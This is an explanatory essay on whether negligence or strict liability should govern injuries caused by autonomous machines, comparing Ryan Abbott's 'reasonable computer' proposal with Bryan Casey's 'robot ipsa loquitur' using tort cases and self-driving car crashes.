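# Negligence or strict liability for autonomous systems: Ryan Abbott's "reasonable robot", Bryan Casey's "robot ipsa loquitur" and the case for strict liability

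## How the law decides who pays for an accident

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue for compensation from whoever caused the injury. In England and the United States, a claim over an accident usually rests on one of two rules. Negligence makes the defendant pay only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took reasonable care. Legal scholars disagree about which rule should apply when an autonomous machine, such as a self-driving car, hurts someone and the victim sues the manufacturer.

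In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) argues that a supplier who can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Bryan Casey (2019) argues that existing law is adequate because courts can infer fault from the records such machines keep of their own accidents. A third group argues that makers should pay whether or not anyone was at fault. All three positions build on much older doctrine, most of it from cases involving hay, barges, flour and soda bottles.

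### Negligence and the cost of care

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove four things, each as more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. To decide whether the defendant breached the duty, courts compare what the defendant did with a standard of care, which is what a "reasonable person" would have done in the same circumstances.

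The usual citation for that standard is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove built a hay rick at the edge of his land, near two cottages that Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay can heat up and ignite, and for five weeks people warned Menlove that this rick might. He had insurance, and told one of them that "he would chance it". He later cut a chimney through the rick, but it caught fire anyway and the cottages burned down. His lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since a man should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking great intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument because a rule fitted to each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said juries should ask instead what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

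The judges took the prudent man from older cases about borrowed and entrusted goods, and did not think they were inventing anything. The legal scholar Simon Stern finds a similar figure, the "person of an ordinary capacity", in a fraud case from 1703, according to his abstract in the blog post *Whence Cometh the Legal Notion of "The Reasonable Person"?* (2015).

The best-known answer to how much care a prudent person would take is in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug crew in New York harbor carelessly readjusted the lines on a tier of six barges, and the tier broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it below the waterline. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the attendant who should have been on board had left the evening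 before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the missing attendant counted against the barge's owner. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

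that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that barges were constantly shifting about in a crowded wartime harbor, that the work was hasty, and that having someone aboard during daylight working hours was a fair thing to ask. So the first famous use of the formula went against the party asking for money. The owner recovered all of the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

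Suppose a maker of self-driving cars could add a sensor for $100 per vehicle, and the sensor would lower the chance of a $1 million injury by 1 in 20,000. The expected benefit is $1,000,000 ÷ 20,000, or $50 per vehicle. Because the sensor costs more than that, leaving it out is not negligent under the formula. A person whom the sensor would have saved from injury therefore gets nothing under negligence and full damages under strict liability. If the price fell to $30, below the expected benefit, a maker that still omitted the sensor would be negligent and would pay under both rules.

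On these figures, strict liability would not lead the maker to install the $100 sensor, because a maker that pays for every injury still does better to accept $50 of expected damages than to spend $100 avoiding them. Under either rule, it does better to buy the $30 sensor. The choice of rule changes who bears the loss from accidents that were not worth preventing and, through the price of the car, how much driving goes on (the activity level). The example assumes that everybody knows the figures. In practice, a victim suing in negligence has to find the missing precaution and persuade a jury that it was worth its price, which can be the hardest part of the case.

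### Accidents that speak for themselves

Courts have long had a way to help victims who cannot say what went wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1863, a man was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from an upper window and struck him on the shoulder. One witness saw it falling, but nobody could say why it fell, and the trial judge threw the case out for lack of any evidence of negligence.

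The appeal judges gave Byrne his £50. While counsel for the flour dealer was still arguing, Chief Baron Pollock remarked that there are cases "of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur", Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". According to *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007), nearly all commentators treat this as the phrase's first appearance in negligence law. Pollock reasoned that barrels do not roll out of warehouses without some negligence, and that this one was in the dealer's custody and under his servants' control. He thought it "preposterous" to make the victim call witnesses from the warehouse. Baron Bramwell stressed that the injured man had no means of learning the cause, while the dealer knew it and had chosen not to tell the jury. The dealer therefore had to prove any facts inconsistent with negligence. Pollock agreed with counsel that many accidents raise no presumption of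 negligence.

American courts later reduced this to two elements. The defendant must have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury, and the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen unless the defendant was negligent. Plaintiffs must also show that their own carelessness did not cause the accident. Res ipsa loquitur affects how a plaintiff can prove carelessness, not the standard of care. As his title suggests, Casey proposes applying the doctrine to robots.

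### How strict liability reached products

Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, notes that most scholars think strict liability was the prevailing standard in pre-industrial America. He argues that negligence displaced it when railroads and factory machines began to injure people badly and in large numbers. Strict liability survived for some hazardous activities, such as blasting. A company that dusts crops may have to pay a bystander injured by the dust even if it took every reasonable care beforehand.

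Product liability, the body of law that makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, took longer to become strict. According to Abbott, American courts began with *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware". Later they held that a sale included an implied promise that the goods were sound, but the promise bound only the parties to the contract. Most people bought from a shop, so the manufacturer could argue that it had never dealt with the injured customer. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a case about a wooden car wheel that collapsed, removed that defense in New York, and other states followed. An injured motorist could now sue the manufacturer, but still had to show that it had been careless.

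Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand to the muscle. A restaurant employee threw the pieces away. Escola could not point to a careless act by the bottler and relied entirely on res ipsa loquitur. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages, and a jury then awarded her $2,900, according to the case history *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*.

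In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the majority of the Supreme Court of California upheld the award. The bottle had been out of the company's hands for at least a day and a half, so the judges held that control at the time of the alleged negligence was enough, provided nobody had damaged the bottle since. For hidden flaws, they relied on a glass company's engineer, who described testing about one bottle in 600 at nine times the normal pressure and called the tests "pretty near" infallible. They concluded that reasonable care would have caught a flaw. The bottler had shown that it took considerable precautions, but the judges left the jury to decide whether that evidence was enough to answer the allegation of negligence.

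Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but disagreed with the reasoning. If a jury may find negligence however good the evidence of care, he wrote, "the negligence rule approaches the rule of strict liability", and the court would do better to impose that liability openly. He also argued on policy grounds that manufacturers are better able than the public to foresee some hazards and stop others from recurring. An injury may ruin the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers. The victim also knows nothing of the manufacturing process, so she cannot contradict the company's account of it.

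Nineteen years later Traynor wrote for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. While he was using it as a lathe, a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late under the law of sales. The Supreme Court of California held that the law of sales did not matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it sells an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the article injures someone. The court said the purpose was to put the cost of such injuries on manufacturers instead of on "injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves". Greenman might well have won without the new rule. His experts had testified that the set screws were inadequate and that there were better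 ways to fasten the parts, and the court said the jury could reasonably have found negligence.

The American Law Institute, a private body, publishes "Restatements" of the law that courts often adopt. In 1965 it included the rule as section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The rule covers anyone who, as part of their business, sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". It applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care", and even if the victim never bought anything from that seller. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reports that the vast majority of states have adopted the rule.

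### What counts as a defect

Section 402A makes the seller's care irrelevant but still requires a defect. The Open Casebook, another teaching text, points out that people can get hurt by products that work exactly as they should, and the seller does not owe them anything for that alone. The Institute's third Restatement, published in 1998, sorts defects into three kinds. For each kind, the plaintiff has to show that the defect existed at the time of sale and caused the harm.

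A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from its intended design, such as a badly soldered camera in a self-driving car. The maker pays for the harm it causes however careful the maker was, but the plaintiff has to prove the departure, and courts can be strict about this. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which the CALI chapter reprints, a nearly new pickup lurched and hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. The owner said the assembly broke first and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash broke it. A jury awarded the owner $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications. The court added that in Texas a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

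A design defect is present in every unit of a product. Under the third Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. If driving software misjudges motorcycles, that would normally count as a design defect, since every car of the model runs the same code. The alternative design requirement has been controversial, partly because the plaintiff has the burden of proving that such a design exists.

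A failure-to-warn claim works the same way, but with reasonable instructions or warnings instead of an alternative design. The plaintiff must show that the instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without them. A maker that never told owners to keep the cameras clean might face such a claim.

The tests for the second and third kinds use the word "reasonable" again. If a court decides that a car without the $100 sensor is still reasonably safe, the victim loses a design-defect claim just as she would lose in negligence, even though lawyers file the claim under strict liability. Casey concludes that design-defect law requires fault, whereas Abbott treats product liability as strict.

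Section 3 of the third Restatement applies the idea behind *Byrne* to products, so a jury can infer a defect even if the plaintiff cannot identify a particular one. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale. Under res ipsa loquitur, by contrast, the jury infers negligence. Similar accidents with the same product, the timing of the malfunction, or an expert's elimination of other causes can support the inference of a defect.

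The Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) shows how narrow section 3 can be. Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer deployed for no reason in 2016 and sent her into a hillside. The module that should have logged the deployment recorded neither it nor the crash, and no one could explain why. Her expert proposed taking the module apart, but no one did. The judges held that she could not use section 3 because the product still existed and she had not finished examining it, though they acknowledged that other courts disagree. Even apart from that, they thought her evidence was too weak. The car was fourteen years old and had had three owners and at least two earlier accidents or incidents, so it was hard to say that any defect dated from the original sale.

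### When nobody is driving

After an ordinary collision, the victim first makes a claim against the other driver, and the dispute is about what that driver did, such as whether she was speeding or whether she looked before changing lanes. If she was driving for work, her employer generally pays for her negligence. The car's manufacturer is involved only if something was wrong with the car.

Without a driver, there is no such conduct to examine. Software sets the speed and chooses the lane, and the people who decided how it would do so work for the manufacturer or its suppliers. Gifford compares this change with the one in the nineteenth century, when machines took over the force behind accidents; now they are taking over the decisions as well. In December 2017, a General Motors self-driving car knocked down a motorcyclist in San Francisco. He sued General Motors but alleged, as he might have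 against a human driver, that the car had driven negligently.

The victim now faces the questions of product liability: whether this unit was built as designed, whether a reasonable alternative design existed, and whether the warnings were adequate. Answering them usually takes engineers and access to the maker's data, whereas a bystander's testimony might once have been enough. The shift to product liability is less complete when the maker expects a human to watch the road and take over, because that person can still be blamed.

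When a computer replaces a human driver, its maker has to answer for accidents that used to be someone else's responsibility. Abbott objects that courts judge the same swerve into a motorcyclist under negligence if a person was driving and under strict liability if a computer was. This gives a business choosing between the two a legal reason to prefer the person, even when the computer is the safer driver.

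## Abbott's proposal to judge safer machines by negligence

Abbott would take some machine accidents out of product liability and judge them by negligence, as if a person had been at the controls. Once computers are safer than people at a task and practical to use, he would judge people by what a computer would have done.

### Three crane accidents

Abbott uses three imaginary accidents on a building site to distinguish kinds of machine injury. In the first, a crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passerby. In the second, the crane tips over onto a passerby while the operator is using it normally. In the third, a computer runs the crane with nobody aboard, mistakes the drop-off point and drops the frame on a passerby.

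Abbott says that under current law the operator in the first accident is liable in negligence, and the employer may be too. In the second accident, the crane's manufacturer and retailer are strictly liable, even if they took the utmost care. The law treats the third accident like the second because the computer is part of a product. Abbott thinks the law should treat it like the first, because the same mistake led to the same injury and the only difference is that a computer was doing the operator's job.

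Abbott calls the third case a computer-generated tort, meaning harm done by an autonomous machine performing a task that a person could have performed. He considers a machine autonomous if someone gives it a task and it determines how to carry the task out. Whether programmers wrote fixed rules or trained a neural network doesn't matter, since the passerby is hurt either way. The machine also doesn't have to replace an actual worker. Harm done by a new taxi company's self-driving cars counts even if the company has never used any other kind, because people could have driven them. The category covers only the driving software, however. A person couldn't do the engine's job, so the maker stays strictly liable for a defective engine.

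The line is harder to draw when a person and a computer share the work. Abbott accepts that autonomy is a matter of degree, and would let courts hold both liable when both are at fault. Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, argues against using autonomy to separate products from "thinking algorithms". She looks instead at which reasons for product liability, such as promoting safety, apply to a particular algorithm.

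### How the rule would work

Strict liability still applies by default, unless the manufacturer proves that its machine is, more likely than not, safer on average than a person. Abbott puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer because encouraging automation does harm while people are still better at the task.

The average covers all the accidents the machine might have, not just the kind that happened. Suppose self-driving cars have fewer collisions than people do, but more collisions with white cars. The owner of a white car would still have to sue in negligence. Abbott reasons that fewer collisions overall is better, as long as the ones with white cars are no more harmful than the rest. He would also apply negligence to a car that is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe as a person in rain. Its maker would probably still pay for the rain accidents, because a machine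 that drives worse than a person in rain will often fail a test based on what a reasonable person would have done.

Once the maker has met its burden, the court considers what the machine did, not its design. Corner's *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law* reports an example Abbott gave in a webinar. If a self-driving car ran a red light without a good reason, and a reasonable person would not have, there is liability regardless of what happened in the software.

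This is an unusual kind of negligence. In *Carroll Towing* the court asked whether the barge's owner had been careless, but under Abbott's proposal a manufacturer that tested its software thoroughly still pays if the car drives worse than a reasonable person would have, much as an employer pays for a careless driver on its staff. The computer owns nothing, so the manufacturer and the other suppliers pay the judgment and divide it under the existing rules of product liability. Abbott considers making the machine's owner pay instead, but owners are often the most likely victims, and manufacturers are better able to improve the product.

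A maker can also lose the negligence standard after the sale. Suppose Tesla presents evidence that its cars will cause one death per 200 million miles, and plaintiffs then show that the real figure is one per 50 million. Human drivers cause about one per 100 million, so the cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers rather than twice as safe, and strict liability applies again. Abbott considers letting a maker keep the negligence standard if it honestly believed its prediction, but rejects the idea because it would reward makers for not examining closely how their cars perform.

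### The fatality arithmetic

Abbott admits that his rule would give makers less incentive to improve their machines than strict liability does. He defends this trade-off with an example in which a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving car causes one per billion, and each drives 10 billion miles.

| Two vehicles, 10 billion miles each | Deaths, first vehicle | Deaths, second vehicle | Total |
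|---|---|---|---|
| A person and a machine | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| A person and a machine made ten times safer | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Two of the original machines | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Making the machine ten times safer saves 9 lives, while replacing the person saves 90, because the person causes most of the deaths. Abbott concludes that at some point it is worth giving up some improvement in the machines to get more of them into use.

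The example assumes that the second machine replaces the person, so it does not show that lighter liability would put more machines into use. It also leaves out what happens if makers take less care. Suppose that under the lighter rule the machine's death rate doubled, to 20 per 10 billion miles. That would add 10 deaths, while moving a tenth of the person's mileage to a machine would save only 8. More than an eighth of the person's mileage would have to move before the change saved lives overall.

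Abbott does not estimate how much driving would switch. He cites a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein as evidence that protecting vaccine makers from liability encouraged them to develop vaccines. But he also calls liability only one factor in a business's decision, and expects consumer demand and the economics of automation to bring in more machines unless the law forbids them. *The Reasonable Robot Standard* (Conklin 2020) concludes from the arithmetic that society should put adoption ahead of safer cars, for example by reducing liability, but gives no evidence of how much driving would switch as a result.

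Abbott mentions other ways to speed up replacement, such as research grants, caps on damages and vouchers for people who trade in a conventional car, like the $3,500 to $4,500 that an earlier federal program paid toward new cars. A voucher would encourage people to switch without reducing what a maker pays for a bad design. Abbott favors moving to negligence over these options partly because it needs no public money or new regulatory work.

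### Judging people against computers

In the second stage, a court would compare a human defendant with a computer. Abbott imagines a person driving at 40 miles an hour on dry pavement when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. A driver who takes a second and a half to react covers 88 feet before braking, and might hit the child without being negligent by today's standard. Under the reasonable-computer standard, the plaintiff could show that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software drives it, and the driver would be liable.

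Abbott defends this with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, where the court refused to lower the standard for a man who said he lacked intelligence. He also cites *Roberts v. Ring*, a 1919 Minnesota case about a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing who ran over a seven-year-old boy. The driver was liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped. If computers set the standard, every human driver would be in that man's position. Abbott concedes that this may look unfair to people doing their best, but thinks it would be more unfair to leave victims uncompensated for injuries that a computer would have avoided. People could still drive at their own risk, though he expects their insurance to become prohibitively expensive compared with insurance for self-driving cars.

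The standard would apply only if the plaintiff showed that a computer could have performed the task and that the defendant could practicably have used one. The plaintiff could not show this if no such computer existed, if the defendant could not get one, or if it cost too much, like a perfectly safe Tesla priced at $1 million. The standard also would not apply if there were an overriding reason not to automate, such as a regulation requiring a human operator.

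Abbott rejects a simpler rule, that a reasonable person lets the computer drive, because of cases like black ice. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person in general but half as safe on ice, and a woman driving herself skids on black ice that a careful human driver could not have handled. She is liable under the simpler rule because she should not have been driving at all, but not under the reasonable-computer standard if the computer would have skidded too. Abbott prefers the second result because he thinks the law should not penalize people for driving in conditions where they are safer than the computer.

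Abbott also expects the comparison to be easier than guessing what a reasonable person would have done, since engineers can measure a computer's reaction time. That seems right for the child in the road if the court considers only what happens after the child appears. But a computer might already have been driving more slowly, or might have taken another street. The earlier the choices the court considers, the closer it comes to asking whether the person should have been driving, which is the question Abbott wanted to avoid.

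Eventually the reasonable-computer standard would apply to machines as well, so a court might compare a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary technology, the average or the safest. If the safest car on the market sets the standard, every other manufacturer pays for accidents that only that car would have avoided.

### What the 2020 book adds

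In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott (2020) presents the tort proposal as one application of a principle he calls AI legal neutrality, that the law should not discriminate between AI and people doing the same task. He also applies it to tax, intellectual property and criminal law. Tax law favors the machine, because a shop that replaces an employee with a chatbot stops paying wage taxes, whereas tort law, in his view, favors the person.

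The book keeps both stages of the proposal, and Conklin finds the calculation about fatalities there too. But Abbott now calls negligence for machines "the least important part of the torts story". Once self-driving cars almost never crash, the choice of rule for them will hardly matter, and people will be the main danger on the road.

In the book, Abbott treats neutrality only as a default and does not argue for giving AI rights. The Law Gazette's review, also called *The Reasonable Robot*, notes that he concedes identical treatment would be undesirable. His own tort rule treats people and machines differently, since a machine that is no safer than a person stays under strict liability while the person is judged by negligence. The principle also leaves open which way to remove a difference, because holding human drivers strictly liable would be neutral too. Conklin finds the tort argument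 persuasive but says the book proposes no specific legislation and lacks deep analysis, which he thinks is understandable given how much it covers.

### Whether machines really face stricter liability

Abbott's argument depends on the claim that machines carry a heavier legal burden than people, which Casey disputes. He names Abbott among the scholars who mistake product liability for a strict regime, and calls the idea a "zombie" because it persists despite being refuted. He says a rule is strict only if it holds defendants liable for conduct that would count as reasonable under negligence, or for conduct without any intent. In most states, a plaintiff who blames a product's design, as a victim of bad driving software normally would, has to prove much the same things as in negligence. Casey agrees that liability for manufacturing defects is strict, but such claims are rare.

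If Casey is right that design-defect law is not strict, Abbott's reform has little to fix. But the two tests can still give different results, because Abbott's compares the machine with a reasonable person and design-defect law compares it with a safer design. Suppose a self-driving car needs 160 feet to stop and hits a child 150 feet ahead, where a reasonable human driver would have hit the child too. Under Abbott's first stage, the maker owes nothing. Under design-defect law, it could well owe damages if a cheap software change would have stopped the car in 100 feet. So the maker can be better off under Abbott's rule even if Casey is right.

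In the red-light example, however, Abbott's rule may make it easier for the plaintiff to win. A plaintiff with a design-defect claim may need experts to find the flaw and propose a better design, but under his rule she can rely on what the car did at the light. In the webinar that Corner describes, Abbott said that product-liability claims over self-driving cars could be very difficult and costly to prove. In 2018 he had argued that strict liability is easier to establish than negligence and that this discourages automation. Either could be true, depending on the accident. But if his rule makes claims like the red-light one much easier to win, makers might pay more than they do now, and the rule would then slow automation.

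Casey also warns against judging machines by human abilities. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street at night in Tempe, Arizona. Based on the dashcam video, the police chief thought no human could have reacted in time. But the car had radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and both work in the dark. Investigators eventually blamed Uber. If Uber had first proved its cars safer than people, a court applying Abbott's first stage and accepting the chief's view would have awarded Herzberg's family nothing. The reasonable-computer standard would avoid that result, but Abbott would not apply it until people could practically automate, because he does not want to hold machines to a higher standard than people.

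In *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2020) concludes that courts can generally apply a reasonableness standard to self-learning algorithms. She proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decision-making. Her standard fits the Herzberg case better than a test of what a person could have seen in the dark.

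### How much safer, and on what evidence

Abbott requires a machine to be safer than a person but does not say by how much. According to Casey, Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes that a maker would no longer face liability for defective design if its fleet data showed its cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Abbott would still judge such cars by negligence.

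Casey objects that Geistfeld does not say how to measure safety, and that nothing in tort law justifies a threshold of twice as safe instead of three or three hundred times as safe. He also objects to using human drivers as the baseline. In 1916, horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago caused nearly seven times as many deaths per vehicle as the city's cars did in 1997, so a similar rule with horse-drawn vehicles as the baseline would have given carmakers immunity long ago. Halving the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States would be an enormous achievement, he says, but nobody wants manufacturers to reduce their safety efforts while 20,000 people a year are still dying.

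Casey calls this blanket immunity, but that overstates it, since Geistfeld keeps some negligence claims and would make manufacturers liable for breaking federal safety regulations. Abbott's rule preserves more liability. A manufacturer that crosses his threshold is still liable for each careless act, such as when a very safe car runs a red light. Until the second stage arrives, though, victims lose compensation for accidents that a better machine would have avoided but a reasonable person would not have.

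In 2018 Abbott already believed that computers were safer drivers than people. He pointed out that the first known death with Tesla's Autopilot came after about 130 million miles, compared with one death per 100 million miles for human drivers. But one death is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 percent range runs from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Autopilot also relied on a person to watch the road, so the figure does not measure how safely a computer drives alone.

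Deaths are so rare that a maker would need a great deal of driving to prove from them that its cars are safer than human drivers. The human rate is one death per 100 million miles, and the maker's cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before a statistician could rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence. A civil court could accept weaker evidence, because it asks only what is more likely than not. Injuries are far more common, so a maker could show a difference in injury rates over many fewer miles.

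Abbott illustrates his rule with deaths but speaks of reducing accidents in general, so a court would have to decide whether fewer injuries are enough to meet it. He also admits that the rule gives makers a reason to misrepresent how safe their machines are, and that even honest research can mislead. Tesla, for example, might fail to consider in its studies how drivers outside California react to self-driving cars. He trusts plaintiffs' lawyers to expose such gaps in court.

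It is also somewhat unclear whom the machine must be safer than, because Abbott sometimes says "a reasonable person" and sometimes asks only that it be safer on average than "a person". Crash statistics for human drivers include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and still crash more often than a sober, attentive one. The difference may not matter for a maker whose cars are far safer than the average driver, but it could decide whether negligence or strict liability applies to a maker whose cars are only slightly safer.

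## Casey's proposal to infer fault from the machine's own records

Casey thinks courts can already work out who was at fault when a robot has an accident, without Abbott's proof of safety and without reading the robot's code. His main example is the lawsuit that the San Francisco motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, brought against General Motors.

### Nilsson v. General Motors

In December 2017 a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was driving itself at 12 miles an hour in heavy traffic in the center lane of Oak Street. The car picked a gap in the lane to its left and began to move over. Nilsson, who had been riding between the center and right lanes at about 17 miles an hour, sped up into the space the car was leaving. Then a minivan slowed, the gap began to close, and the car moved back into the center lane and sideswiped Nilsson, who fell and injured his shoulder and neck.

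The police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it was not safe. He disagreed and sued in January 2018. Most scholars had assumed that the victim of a self-driving car would bring a product-liability claim, but Nilsson alleged that the car "drove in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane". Casey believes this was probably the first time an American court filing had accused a robot of negligence. The parties soon settled, so no court decided whether the car had been negligent.

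Casey calls the question of fault straightforward and suspects that this helped the case settle quickly. But General Motors settled even though the police had blamed the motorcyclist. Cruise's accident report gives speeds and positions, but even a more detailed record would not have shown whether a careful driver would have gone back without checking for a motorcycle, or whether a careful rider would have entered the gap.

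### Closed-loop and open-loop systems

In 2016 Joshua Brown was driving through Florida with his Tesla on Autopilot when a truck turned left in front of him. Neither he nor the car braked, and the crash killed him. Newspapers called it the first driverless fatality. The truck driver said that Brown had been going too fast to see and had been watching a Harry Potter film. The car's data put his speed at 74 miles an hour in a 65 zone, and investigators found no evidence of the film. They cited the truck driver for failing to give way. The data also counted against Brown. He apparently had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when he should have, and he had about seven seconds to react to the truck.

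Casey does not consider Brown's crash a driverless accident, because Tesla required Brown to watch the road. Casey asks whether a particular automated system was active when the harm happened and, if so, whether it ruled out, or should have ruled out, any expectation that a person would step in. If both answers are yes, the system was closed-loop, and the manufacturer is responsible for how it operated. Otherwise, the human operator is responsible in the usual way.

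The same car can pass the test in one accident and fail it in another. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and many scholars expect the law to change around level 4, where the car can cope even if a person ignores its request to take over. Casey considers the levels a distraction. If Autopilot had suddenly accelerated into the truck because of a software error, Brown would have had no chance to intervene, and the system would have been closed-loop. Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car is also closed-loop. Nilsson's accident qualifies too, even though Cruise had a safety driver behind the wheel, because the car issued no warning or request for help.

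Some Autopilot crashes are easy to classify. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes one in which a Tesla hit a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. Since the system was no longer in control, the driver is responsible.

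*Benavides v. Tesla* is a harder case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot and bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee was supposed to be watching the road, so this was an open-loop crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami still put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026). In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

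So the test can identify a responsible driver without ruling out a responsible manufacturer. Casey accepts this up to a point. After Brown's death, the federal road-safety regulator found that Autopilot had worked as designed, while the Safety Board said that Tesla should have done more to stop drivers from misusing it. Casey treats that as a question about how well a car supervises its driver rather than how well it drives. But both agencies had used the car's data to reconstruct the crash, and such data could not have settled their disagreement about what Tesla should have done.

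### From a log to an inference of fault

Scholars such as Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin fear that lawsuits over self-driving cars would become long, expensive arguments about algorithms. Casey replies that courts have never understood human brains either. Nobody can fully explain how a driver decides in a fraction of a second whether to turn across traffic, but a court can look at what the driver did and use traffic codes, road signs and rules of thumb to decide whether it was reasonable. He sees no reason why courts could not use similar shortcuts for robots, with performance measures and road tests suited to them. Courts already handle cases involving modern cars, which contain about 150 million lines of code.

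Robots also make it easier to find out what happened in an accident. A self-driving car has to track its surroundings to drive, so its cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors produce a detailed record of the accident. An ordinary car's event data recorder mainly captures what the car itself was doing.

Casey then compares the software to the flour dealer's warehouse in *Byrne v. Boadle*. A court could infer from a car's behavior that something was wrong with its code, just as a jury could infer negligence from the falling barrel. Casey would presume that the machine was at fault unless the record points to a careless person, in which case he would presume that it was not.

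That last step goes further than res ipsa loquitur does. If a tree falls in front of a self-driving car and the car hits it, no person was careless, but the car wasn't necessarily defective either. Casey accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. The victim still has to show that this kind of accident does not ordinarily happen without negligence or a defect. If courts skipped that requirement, manufacturers would pay for blameless accidents too, and the rule would come close to the strict liability that he opposes. Appeal courts do enforce such limits. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial court had wrongly told jurors they could infer that he was negligent unless he proved otherwise.

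A record of what the car did also doesn't establish how careful its maker was. Suppose the log shows that a car failed to detect a pedestrian whom the $100 sensor from the earlier example would have detected. To argue that leaving out the sensor was negligent, the victim would need engineers' testimony and cost figures, which the log doesn't contain.

The inference is strongest for gross errors, such as driving into a stopped car in daylight, because a manufacturer that takes reasonable care will have eliminated nearly all of them. As the cars improve, more of the remaining accidents will be ones that reasonable care would not have prevented, so the inference should weaken. Courts could avoid this weakening by judging the car's driving instead of the manufacturer's care, as Nilsson's complaint did and as Abbott proposes. Casey does not choose between these approaches because he thinks negligence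 and design defect are nearly equivalent.

### The steps Casey proposes

To turn the idea into a formal rule, Casey first sorts closed-loop accidents by who was involved and how clear the evidence is.

| Who was involved | Clear evidence of the cause | No clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A robot and a person or property | The records decide who was at fault | The victim relies on res ipsa loquitur and the manufacturer has to answer |
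| Only robots | The records decide who was at fault | Companies and their insurers sort it out |

A court would first look for direct evidence that a person had been careless and, finding none, could infer that the robot was at fault. If the cause remained unknown, the manufacturer could offer evidence to clear itself, and the jury could hold it liable if it failed. In most states the jury may draw this inference but does not have to. In a few, the law presumes negligence until the defendant rebuts it. Casey suggests that a consistent rule may become more important as accidents multiply, though he expects unexplained accidents between robots to be extremely rare. The insurance of the company running the service would cover passengers, so they would not have to argue about algorithms themselves.

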